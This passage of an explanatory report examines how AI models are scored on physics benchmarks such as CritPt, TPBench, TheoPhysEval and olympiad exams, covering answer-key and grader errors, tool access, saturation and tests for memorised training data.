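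Unequal tool access makes some of these gaps hard to interpret. In the team's own tests on the three benchmarks with original questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash could use tools, while Gemini and Qwen3.8-27B could not. After correction, Gemini trailed the leader, which had tools, by 13.8, 9.2 and 32.9 points on these benchmarks. It trailed by 0.3, 6.8 and 1.2 points on the other three, where no model had tools. The benchmarks with original questions are also harder, so the comparison cannot show how much of Gemini's deficit is due to weaker physics ability.

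Artificial Analysis's run of the original CritPt provides a partial check, because no model had an agent's tools. Gemini's score was 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's under those equal conditions, and 62% of it after correction. The relative gap between them was therefore already present without tools.

The wider spread is what the formula for the measured ceiling predicts if the original test rejected the same share of every model's correct answers. Dividing each uncorrected CritPt score by the corrected one should then give about the same ratio for every model:

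| Model | Uncorrected score ÷ corrected score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.19 |

Five of the six ratios are close together. Qwen's ratio is based on only 19 accepted answers in 350 attempts. If the corrected scores are right and the models gained few points by luck on faulty questions, these ratios put the original test's measured ceiling between 30% and 40%. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different questions and tools. If tools raised the corrected scores, the true ceiling is higher.

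The original leaderboard fits this estimate. Its top score is 35.7%, and Sous reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 32%.

### Two CritPt scores, 50 points apart

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 CritPt challenges that the auditors reviewed. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for the same model on 70 challenges. Both tests used the original wording and the model's highest reasoning setting, but they differed in the choice of questions, the tools, the answer key and the grader.

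The choice of questions can explain only a small part of the gap. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges with five attempts each means 113 accepted answers. If all of them were on the 56 challenges that the auditors chose, the model would have scored 40.4% on those, which still leaves 42 points of the gap unexplained.

Defective wording can't explain much by itself either, because both tests had the same defects. Repairing 19 challenges and dropping two raised the auditors' score by only five points, to 87.5%. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 35 sound challenges correctly every time, the auditors must have accepted at least 45 of its 84 answers to the 21 defective ones. In those cases the model had reached the interpretation that the reviewer considered right, so an official grader with a correct key and the same interpretation should have accepted the answers too.

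Tools probably helped, but Gemini's results suggest they were not the main cause of the higher scores. Gemini had no tools in either test, and its score tripled, from 17.7% to 54.6% on the repaired challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by a factor of 2.7. Running GPT-5.6 Sol without tools on the repaired challenges would be a simple way to measure the effect of tools.

The auditors' own answer key is a more serious concern, since a reviewer's AI tool could have made the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen's low score does not rule this out, because a weaker model would be less likely to make those mistakes.

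But mistakes in the auditors' key could explain the whole 42-point gap only if they were very common. On 56 challenges, the gap is equivalent to about 24 on which the official result and the auditors' result disagree completely. For that to happen, specialists would have had to adopt the model's wrong answer on more than 40% of the problems in their own fields, after outlining an approach themselves. A few such cases are plausible, and they would make 82.6% somewhat too high.

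The remaining possible causes of the gap are the official grader and the official key. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, citing correct answers that the graders of PHYBench and PRISM-Physics rejected. This is the most likely explanation, but their data don't show whether the grader rejects correct answers or the key contains wrong ones, because the official solutions are secret and the grading server returns only a total score.

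Epoch AI also lists CritPt scores, but it takes them from Artificial Analysis, so its leaderboard isn't an independent check.

### The developers' revision of CritPt

The closest thing to a response from CritPt's developers is CritPt v2, which appeared in Artificial Analysis' overall index on 27 October 2026, about six weeks after the audit. According to Artificial Analysis, the developers and other physicists reviewed the challenges to correct underspecified statements, errors and typos. The auditors had reported the same kinds of defects, but Artificial Analysis' description does not mention the audit, so the revision may have started independently.

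Scores on the new version are much higher than on the original, where no model has reached 36%. Seven leading models all solved the same 30 of the new version's 70 problems in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results for the other 40 problems in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. GPT-6 Astra led with 72%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 69%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 61% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 45%. If Astra also solves the 30 easier problems every time, its score on all 70 is about

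(30 + 0.72 × 40)/70 = 84%

This is close to the auditors' corrected scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable, and far from Astra's result on the original. It is useful evidence because it does not depend on the auditors' answer key or judge. CritPt's developers supplied the questions and solutions, and their server graded the answers.

The revision doesn't isolate the cause of the old scores, because it also changed how models answer. They can now run Python code in a sandbox without internet access, and they submit answers through a code template. The new wording, the code tool and any changes to the answer key or the grader could all have contributed to the difference in scores.

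The one direct sign of trouble with the grader came in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis adopted what it calls "grading robustness improvements" from CritPt's developers and regraded every model on CritPt v2. The developers evidently found that their server needed fixing even after they had revised the questions. The October scores above predate that change, and Artificial Analysis does not say how many verdicts changed or in which direction.

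The new version also has different leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the original, whereas two OpenAI models led on the 40 harder problems in October. With so few problems, even Astra's 11-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is about one standard error if the scores are treated as independent.

### Other corrected benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts per problem on CritPt-Corrected, Anthropic's internal revision of CritPt. This is almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5% in the audit. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the two projects used different models, question sets and judges, but it weakens the argument that the Yale reviewers' particular choices produced the high scores.

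Three separate revisions put leading models at roughly 80% to 90% on CritPt. Each revision has a different weakness. Anthropic benefits from high scores, the auditors worked without the official solutions, and CritPt's developers changed the tools along with the questions. No single weakness explains all three results.

Reviews of other science benchmarks have found similar problems. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and concluded that about 30% of the answers were probably wrong. The Yale team found defects in 43% of the physics questions, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the reviews covered different subjects and used different methods.

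In 2026, HLE-Verified checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, and SciCode-Verified did the same for SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Ansari and colleagues note that both found substantially higher scores after expert correction. Defects in the materials can therefore lower scores even on a coding benchmark, where the grader runs the submitted program and doesn't have to recognise rearranged formulas.

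Artificial Analysis has since made its index less exposed to these defects. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with the refined HLE-Diamond and removed SciCode. Artificial Analysis reports a top score of 68% on HLE-Diamond, so a cleaned benchmark can still leave the best models room to improve. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the benchmark's reasoning questions, but 58% and 50%, respectively, on its knowledge questions.

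A corrected benchmark can need correcting again. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, in 2024 after having experts screen an older test to address the same kind of problem. Later audits found more defects in it.

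## Tests built from unpublished research problems

Expert review can repair a faulty question, but it cannot show whether a model worked out the answer or remembered it. Several groups of physicists have therefore built tests from problems with unpublished answers, because a model cannot recall an answer that was never in its training data.

Even if a problem is unpublished, a model may have memorised the method for solving it. Suppose a published paper calculates some quantity for a five-dimensional spacetime, and the test contains the four-dimensional version. Memorising the paper gives a model the equations and the pitfalls but not the new number, so it still has to adapt the equations and solve them. Physicists do the same with papers they have read. Keeping the problems secret also doesn't stop scores from rising as models get better at physics in general, so a test can saturate without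 any leak.

### TPBench

A team based mainly at the University of Wisconsin–Madison released TPBench in February 2025. Its 57 problems come from unpublished research notes, private course material and, in a few cases, very recent papers. The team published ten of the problems with solutions and kept the rest private. A research-level problem in TPBench is about as large as one nontrivial step in a publication.

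Private problems can still reach a developer, because testers have to send them to the model. According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, OpenAI trained on conversations from its chat website but not on queries sent through its API. The TPBench team mostly used the API. Early in the project, they entered some problems on the website, but never the expert solutions.

Models submit their answers as short Python functions. The grading program runs the model's function and the expert's function on the same inputs and compares the resulting numbers, so equivalent formulas count as equal. This avoids the trouble that PHYBench's grader had with the rope problem. However, the team had to leave out problems whose final answer is a tensor, an integral or a spacetime geometry, because equivalent answers of these kinds are hard to compare numerically.

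The team also tried using a language model, GPT-4o, to grade whole solutions. On the research-level problems, it gave an A to 36 of the 55 attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini. Only about 15% of those attempts passed the numerical check.

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (April 2026) reports the newest published scores. The table compares them with o3-mini's results from February 2025. All scores are mean@5 percentages, and o3-mini's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on the five levels.

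| Level | Problems | o3-mini (high) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy undergraduate | 8 | 97 | 100 | 92.5 |
| Undergraduate | 13 | 100 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Easy graduate | 11 | 87 | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| Graduate | 14 | 57 | 41.4 | 40.6 |
| Research | 11 | 15 | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| All | 57 | 70 | 63.2 | 63.7 |

The two newer models scored lower overall than o3-mini had 14 months earlier, but this is poor evidence of a decline in ability. The 2026 test capped responses at 32,768 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut off long derivations, and the two tests may have used different reasoning settings. There were also only 11 research-level problems, so a single problem is worth nine points.

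*AI Reasoning for Theoretical Physics* (Kvasiuk, October 2025) presented a TPBench problem that the best models could solve by then but not a year earlier. Nobody appears to have published TPBench scores for the leading models of autumn 2026. The 21 undergraduate problems were already useless for ranking strong models in 2025, and it is unknown whether the research-level problems can still rank them.

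### CritPt's hidden answers

CritPt uses larger problems. Each of its 71 challenges resembles a small research project that a beginning graduate student might take on. Its developers also broke the challenges down into about 190 smaller tasks, called checkpoints, that help locate where a model goes wrong. According to Epoch AI, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each challenge.

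The answers are arrays of numbers, formulas or Python functions. A guess has a 25% chance of being right on a four-option question, but almost no chance when the answer is an array of numbers. Keeping the official solutions secret prevents only direct copying, because the questions are public and a developer could pay physicists to solve them and train a model on the results.

Models tend to score low on long problems because one mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a challenge has three steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time, it completes all three only 34% of the time (0.7³). If it got each step right 90% of the time, it would complete all three 73% of the time. Scores on such problems can therefore rise quickly after a long period near zero.

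The first independent results came in November 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 9.1%, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 4.9%. GPT-5.2 then reached 11.6%, while several models solved no problems, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32.3%. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the original version with 35.7%.

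CritPt has 70 problems, and each model attempts each problem five times. In a year, the best result rose from 32 accepted answers out of 350 (9%) to 125 (36%). The improvement is real, but 36% is misleadingly low, because leading models score roughly 80% to 90% on corrected versions of the benchmark.

### How experts wrote TheoPhysEval

TheoPhysEval began in about May 2026, when Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected, he told Kagan-Kans (2026) in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. Raju and a colleague then set out to collect more problems from other physicists.

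The designers wanted problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They also asked contributors not to publish their solutions soon. That request ruled out the results physicists care about most, because anyone with an important result would want to publish it.

Some contributors used their notes as a source of problems they had solved but never written up. More often, they changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers, so that the new answer could not be inferred from the old one. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

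The organisers asked experts for the hardest problems they could supply, but did not discard a problem just because an AI agent could solve it. Humanity's Last Exam did filter questions this way, which probably raised its share of faulty ones.

The 50 problems range from fluid flow and competing viruses to quantum field theory and cosmology. The organisers made most answers numerical instead of formulas, as in the axion problem, because using a language model to judge formulas would have added another source of error. They also supplied values for some irrelevant quantities.

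Numerical answers can still be ambiguous. After the final runs, an automated check found two problems that left some conventions open, and the organisers accepted every convention that the agents had used. This was fair to the agents, but accepting more answers after the runs can only raise scores. Astra passed both problems, so without this allowance its score could have been as low as 47.

### Two problems worked through

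One of the easier problems concerns microbes whose population X fluctuates at random. Its growth rate falls as X increases, in proportion to either X or X². In both cases, X has a long-run mean and variance of 1. The task is to find how much larger a water sample has to be in the X² case to have a 95% chance of containing at least one cell.

In the first case, the long-run distribution of X is e^(−X). The probability that a sample of volume V contains no cells is e^(−VX), which averages to 1/(1 + V). Setting this average to 0.05 gives V = 19. In the second case, the distribution is proportional to X^(a−1) e^(−X²/s²). The conditions on the mean and variance fix a at about 0.59 and s at about 2.6, and the same calculation gives V ≈ 61. The ratio of the second volume to the first is 3.2. Every agent solved this problem both with and without web access.

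A much harder problem is to find the "Page time" of a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. Radiation from the string becomes entangled with its interior, and the Page time is when the entropy that measures this entanglement stops growing and levels off. The string is in a four-dimensional spacetime that ends on two branes (membranes) tilted at an angle of π/10.

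The entropy is proportional to the area of a surface in the spacetime, and two surfaces compete to set it. Both start at a place on the boundary called the defect. One passes through the horizon to a matching defect on the other side, and its area grows with time. The other ends on a brane and has a constant area. The smaller area determines the entropy, so the Page time t satisfies

A_horizon(t) = A_brane

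Chandra and colleagues expected a solver to go through four steps:

1. Find an earlier paper, which Raju co-wrote, on the same problem in five dimensions.
2. Rewrite its equations for four dimensions.
3. Solve them numerically. The equations break down at the end points, so the solver uses a series approximation there and a "shooting" method in between, which means guessing a starting value, following the solution across and adjusting the guess until the far end fits.
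4. Compare the two areas and read off the time at which they are equal.

Raju took about a day to solve this problem, even though he was adapting his own earlier calculation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got the answer with and without web access. Two weaker agents with web access used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged, and three agents without web access calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces.

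### Results with and without web access

Chandra and colleagues tested five agents on two tracks. The agents could run code on both tracks but could search the web only on the realistic track, not on the isolated one. Each agent had up to eight hours for most problems, with no limit on cost.

Each agent ran once per track, and the published grades for each problem also make it possible to count how many results changed between the two:

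| Agent | Realistic track | Isolated track | Solved only with web access | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 6 | 11 |
| **All five, out of 250** | **177** | **174** | **22** | **19** |

On the realistic track, the three-problem gap between Astra and Opus is too small to rank them. The gap between Opus and Gemini is convincing, because Opus solved every problem that Gemini solved and 12 more (p = 0.0005 by McNemar's test). Gemini 3.8 Flash is a fast, cheap model, so this result doesn't show how Google's best model would perform. TheoPhysEval is thus saturated for the two leading agents but still separates them from weaker ones.

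Astra's run on the realistic track cost $116, or $2.33 per problem. Opus cost about twice as much and DeepSeek about a third as much.

GLM did better without web access mainly because of four linked problems in electronic-structure theory. It failed all four on the realistic track, where it made an early sign error, and solved all four on the isolated track. On the other 46 problems, it scored 21 and 22. The organisers had also supplied some of the key papers for the four linked problems, which made the lack of web access less of a disadvantage.

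### Have the models memorised the literature?

Web access made little difference to the totals, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

The small average difference is weak evidence for this. Across all five agents, web access added three solved problems out of 250, or 1.2 percentage points. Because 41 individual results changed, the standard error is √41/250, or 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with a benefit of about six points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the agents all attempted the same problems and each ran only once.

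An average effect near zero could also mean that web access helped on some problems and hurt on others. The agents that copied the five-dimensional formulas had found the right paper but misused it. Opus solved a problem about particles in a swirling fluid without web access, but with access it made a similar mistake, taking the starting conditions from a related paper instead of from the problem.

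Many of the other problems contain everything a solver needs. One gives the full energy matrix for electrons on a lattice and asks where two energy levels meet. Equal scores on such a problem are therefore not evidence that the models relied on memory.

Individual problems are more persuasive evidence of memorisation. One is to find the allowed frequencies of a wave in a spacetime geometry that is specified only by a citation to a 2016 paper and a list of the paper's parameters. A physicist would have to read the paper to know what the symbols mean. Astra and Opus solved the problem without web access, and it is hard to see how they could have without remembering the geometry. DeepSeek solved it only with web access, as expected if it had not memorised the geometry.

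The expected solution to another problem starts from a construction in a May 2026 paper. Astra, Opus and Gemini solved the problem without web access. They may have seen the paper in training or reached the result from older work. Testing agents only on problems whose source papers appeared after their training ended would help separate memory from reasoning.

Remembering published methods does not invalidate the scores, because the answers were new. Leaked answers would be a more serious problem. Chandra and colleagues report that some contributors used AI tools while solving their problems, so they cannot rule out that a developer obtained the material and trained on it. A developer had little time to do this with problems written for the test, because OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, about four months after Raju's first experiment. Problems from older research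 notes could have leaked earlier.

AI tools could have introduced a model's mistakes into the answer key as well, a risk that the audit of CritPt shared.

The protection is also temporary. The organisers have now put all the problems and their solutions online, though one problem has no unique solution, so high scores by models trained after October 2026 will be harder to interpret.

### When the expert is wrong

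Astra's first score on the finished set was nearly 90%. To find out where it was going wrong, the organisers gave it the experts' solutions to the problems it had apparently failed. According to Kagan-Kans, Astra's response attributed the mistakes to the experts. The experts rechecked their work and corrected the subtle errors they found. In every such case, Astra's original answer was right. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted that he wrote one of the wrong solutions. He now uses Astra to check one of his old papers for errors each day.

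A rise from nearly 90% to 98% implies that about five of the solutions, or a tenth of the test, were corrected. Leading specialists had written these solutions to problems they chose, often based on their own papers. Before the corrections, a model that solved every problem correctly would therefore have scored close to 90%, and Astra had already reached that score.

When a model is more accurate than the experts who write the answer key, most of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. Suppose experts get 10% of their solutions wrong, a model gets 2% of its answers wrong, and the errors are independent. Out of 1,000 problems, only the key would be wrong on 98, only the model on 18, and both on 2. A grader using the key would reject up to 118 answers, of which 98 would be correct.

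The experts knew Astra's answer when they rechecked their own, which could have influenced them. The grades partly ease this concern because Opus, a model from another company, matched the final key on at least one track for every problem except the unsolved one and one about the convergence of an infinite series. Opus therefore reached the same result at least once for nearly all the corrected solutions. Both models could have made the same mistake, but they are unlikely to agree by chance on a number with several digits.

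The organisers describe rechecking only solutions that disagreed with Astra's answers. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. Having a second expert solve every problem independently would be a better check, but few people are qualified, and each problem might take them several days.

### The problem no agent solved

In the one problem that no agent solved, the task is to find a differential equation that produces a curve shown in a picture. The equation may have at most five terms, no derivatives above first order, and only round numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 as coefficients.

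The author had generated the curve from this equation:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

The D terms are fractional derivatives, which lie between a function and its ordinary first derivative and depend on the whole curve since t = 0. The delay term, f(t − 1), makes the curve's slope depend on its height one unit of time earlier. The function is constant at −1.1 before t = 0, so during the first unit of time the delay term contributes 500 × (−1.1) = −550. This cancels the last term, so the delay has no visible effect on that stretch of the curve.

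Finding the equation behind a curve is much harder than calculating a curve from an equation. Other equations might also fit the curve, and the organisers would have accepted any that matched well by eye. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay but did not find the right numbers.

Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem may seem unfair, because it stretches the meaning of "differential equation". They defend it as typical of research, where physicists have to infer a process from imprecise data and sometimes drop their starting assumptions. That is a fair description of research, but a solver who reads the question literally would exclude the intended answer. A reviewer applying the standard from Ansari and colleagues' audit could reasonably call this a benchmark error. In that case, a careful solver could expect to score at most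 49 out of 50, which is what Astra scored.

### Why Raju plans no second edition

In September 2026, when Raju presented preliminary results at a colloquium, leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was ready, Astra scored nearly 90%, even before the corrections. The set of problems had changed, so the rise does not measure progress on a fixed test. Still, TheoPhysEval was saturated before its release in October, which shows how quickly this can happen to a new benchmark.

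Raju told Kagan-Kans there would be no second edition. Contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could, and he thought the test had reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Physicists could still give agents open research questions, but he did not consider that an evaluation, because nobody has answers to check the agents' answers against.

His argument holds for problems of this size. Contributors had to know the answer, give up the chance to publish it, and do the work without academic credit. Under those conditions, most offered about a day's work. The best agents might still fail at a longer calculation, but an expert who had spent months on one would be unlikely to contribute it, and its answer key would be more likely to contain an error.

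Well-defined problems set in other ways may leave models more room to improve. *PHYRD* (October 2026), a theoretical physics benchmark, includes 63 multi-part problems about reproducing research results. A model gets full credit only if every part is correct, including details such as a normalisation or the conditions under which a result holds. Without tools, the best of five models solved 43 problems completely, and the next best solved 41.

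Of the 63 problems, only six were solved by none of the five models. If the accepted answers to the other 57 are right, a perfect solver could score at least 90%, well above the leading model's 68%. Ten problems were each solved by exactly one model, so the models still have different strengths. The leading model had no tools, however, whereas Astra's near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval came from an agent that could run code and search the web.

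## New exams and altered questions as tests of memorisation

It is difficult to check directly whether a model was trained on the questions or answers of a public test. Developers can search their training data for test questions, but such a search misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders rarely have access to the data. An outsider can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, the question was almost certainly in its training data, but a model that fails this check may still have learned the answer.

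Researchers therefore often test for memorisation indirectly. They give models exams written after the models' training data ends, or they change the numbers, the conditions or even the laws of physics in familiar questions.

### Exam dates and training cutoffs

The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), an annual contest for secondary-school students, has a theory exam with three new problems worth 10 points each. Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is supposed to end. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a cutoff of January 2025. Students sat the 2025 theory exam on 21 July, so it appears to test the model on problems that were not in its training data.

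*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) argues that this is too optimistic. The cutoff usually describes pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers then train the model further on smaller sets of high-quality reasoning problems, which can be newer than the cutoff. The release date is therefore a safer guide to whether a model could have seen an exam, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February 2026, seven months after this one.

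| System | Was the model out before the exam? | Score on IPhO 2025 theory | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 21.4 of 30 | Humans |
| Physics Supernova, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 23.5 of 30 | Humans |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 22.7 of 29.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| GPT-5 | No | 22.3 of 29.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | No | 26.3 of 30 | A Gemini model |
| Huang's agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 30 of 30 | Huang |

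The most reliable result is the agent's score of 23.5 points in *Physics Supernova* (2025), which would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants. According to Huang, no other study of the exam used both human graders and a model that could not have trained on the questions.

The scores out of 29.4 come from *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025. *HiPhO* left out drawing tasks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to apply the official marking schemes. A correct final answer earned full marks, and a wrong one could still earn marks for correct steps. The top five models scored 22.7, 22.3, 20.2, 19.0 and 18.7. Three of them passed the gold-medal threshold of 19.7, but the best student scored 29.2. The top two models differed by 0.4 points, less than the 1.3-point difference between the human and automatic grades for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exam did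 not show which was better.

The reported score of 93.5%, or about 28 points, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro appears to come from Meta's comparison of that model with its own Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes blinded human grading based on the official scoring, with results averaged over three solutions to each problem. For rival models, Meta generally reports the higher of the developer's score and its own reproduction, so it's unclear who ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the exam. The model was also released after the exam.

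### A perfect score on a corrected exam

Huang's agent got full marks in all five runs, but it took a corrected version of the exam. Huang used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for errors in the official materials, checked the results by hand, and confirmed three errors.

One error was in a graph of orbital speed against distance from the centre of a galaxy. An object in a circular orbit of radius r has speed v = √(GM/r), where M is the mass inside the orbit, so v√r = √(GM). This quantity cannot fall as r grows, because a larger orbit cannot enclose less mass, but on the exam's graph it does. Contestants had to read a point off the curve and calculate a mass, and some points gave values outside the allowed range of ±25% even when read accurately. Later in the same problem, one figure implied that light from a gas cloud shifts to lower frequencies, while the next showed a shift to higher ones.

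The agent's score also depended on how it worked. For the second problem, it wrote four draft solutions to each part and merged them in two rounds. For the other two, it wrote code to measure distances on the figures. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 25.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 23.2 on Wizwand's *Physics Olympiad Reasoning on IPhO 2025*, a page that collects published results. The solutions had been online for months, which evidently wasn't enough to give either model full marks. The agent and the plain model share the same training data, so memorisation can't explain the five-point difference between them.

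The drafts also contain evidence against simple recall. In one part of the second problem, the correct answer is a force that pushes a mass away from the centre in proportion to its displacement. Five of the 20 drafts added a minus sign, which would make the force pull the mass back. In the next part, five of the 20 drafts added the same wrong sign while copying the correct result. Huang suspects that the model's training data contained too many springs, for which the minus sign is correct. A model that had memorised the official solution would probably not have made this mistake, but one that relied on familiar patterns might.

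### Older exams against newer ones

If memorisation raised scores substantially, a model should do better on older exams than on newer ones of equal difficulty. HiPhO includes six contests with exams from both 2024 and 2025, which allows a rough test. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores as a percentage of the marks available to it. The gold-medal threshold, as a percentage of full marks, roughly indicates how hard students found each exam.

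| Contest | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2024 → 2025 | Gold threshold, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International (IPhO) | 88 → 77 | 69 → 66 |
| European (EuPhO) | 78 → 51 | 68 → 55 |
| Nordic-Baltic (NBPhO) | 72 → 74 | 37 → 40 |
| Pan Pearl River Delta (PanPhO) | 65 → 60 | 52 → 42 |
| Pan Pearl River Delta mechanics test | 70 → 70 | 51 → 52 |
| F=MA, a US qualifying exam | 88 → 91 | 56 → 60 |
| **Average** | **77 → 71** | **56 → 52** |

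The model's average fell by about six points and the threshold by about three. The model's extra three-point drop could reflect an advantage from having seen the older exams. With only six contests, the 95% interval for this difference runs from a ten-point advantage on the older exams to a four-point disadvantage.

Even the three points may have another cause. Nearly all of the model's extra decline was on the IPhO and EuPhO, and the 2025 exams in both contests had problems that depended heavily on reading figures. GPT-5 scored 22.3 points on the 2025 IPhO, up from 20.2 on the 2024 one. It came out after both exams, so it could have trained on either.

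This comparison works only for models released before or soon after the newer exams. According to the *HiPhO* project page, Gemini 3 Pro had reached gold-medal level on all 13 exams by December 2025, but the exams were all public by then.

### Exams from 2026

The 2026 IPhO took place in Bucaramanga, Colombia, from 4 to 12 July (Simmons, *High schoolers compete in European and International Physics Olympiads*, 2026). Huawei's assistant Celia scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory exam, well above the gold threshold, according to 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026), a promotional article on a Beijing news portal. The article says that Celia officially took part, received the same problems as the students and was marked by the official standard. It also quotes the IPhO secretariat calling the result "a historic milestone".

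If Celia answered during the contest, it can't have trained on the questions. The article gives no training cutoff and doesn't mention whether Celia could search the web. It also reports only one system's score, so it doesn't show whether the exam would distinguish between the leading models.

The newspaper 羊城晚报 compared eight models on China's June 2026 university entrance exam in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Two experienced teachers graded the written answers blind. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first on the set of subjects that includes physics, with 708 points out of 750. Overall totals were close, although scores varied more in mathematics and physics than in the language subjects. The newspaper reconstructed the questions from versions circulating online and used the models' public websites, so the conditions were not tightly controlled. The result still suggests that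 a new exam can be close to saturation on the day students sit it.

New exams reduce the risk of contamination, but they are short. The parts of each IPhO problem also build on one another, so a model can lose several points through a single misreading.

### Changing the numbers

Testers can alter an old exam instead of waiting for a new one. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 500 problems with numerical answers. A model's answer counts as correct if it is within 1% of the reference. The fixed part of the benchmark has 400 graduate or olympiad-level problems. The other 100 are somewhat easier, and a program changes their numbers to produce new versions.

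The July 2025 results are now of historical interest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the fixed part, with 43.0%. Zhang and colleagues chose those problems partly because models tended to get them wrong. Selecting problems this way can also raise the share of faulty reference solutions, as it probably did for Humanity's Last Exam.

On the 100 variable problems, 15 models averaged 69% with the original numbers and 47% with changed ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this drop of 22.5 points that models often rely on superficial pattern matching. But they also changed the scoring rule, giving a model credit for a changed problem only if it solved all three new versions.

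The stricter rule could explain the whole drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% on the original problems and 53% on the changed ones. A model that found every version of a problem equally difficult could get the same scores:

| Problems | Chance of solving any one version | Expected credit, original | Expected credit, all three variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 100% | 35 | 35 |
| 60 | 67% | 40 | 18 |
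| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **75** | **53** |

This hypothetical model has memorised nothing, and its answers to the 60 problems in the middle row are unreliable. The same kind of explanation fits the scores of all 15 models. If a model were equally likely to solve every problem, its score under the stricter rule would be the cube of its original score, which for Gemini is 42% (0.75³). Every model scored higher than the cube of its own original score. A fair test of memorisation would compare average accuracy on the new versions with average accuracy on the originals.

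The original problems also differed from published ones, because Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the scenarios and reviewers then paraphrased the text. A model that had memorised only the wording of a textbook problem might therefore have failed on the original version too.

### Changing the laws of physics

Changing the laws of physics is a more drastic alteration. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three imaginary worlds. In the simplest, force is proportional to velocity (F = mv) instead of acceleration (F = ma). A steady push that lasts three times as long therefore moves a body three times as far, whereas under the real law a body starting from rest would go nine times as far.

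The models read 12 everyday descriptions of how things move, without seeing the law itself. They then had to work out a set of rules, restate them precisely and make predictions about new situations. Each step took place in a new session, which included only the text from the previous steps. The models also had to avoid words such as "acceleration" and "inertia". Two language models judged the results, and a human settled their disagreements if there were too many.

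Each model made five attempts in each world, for a total of 45 trials. In the F = mv world, the results were:

| Model | Found the rules | Restated them correctly | Predicted correctly | Organised the rules well | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
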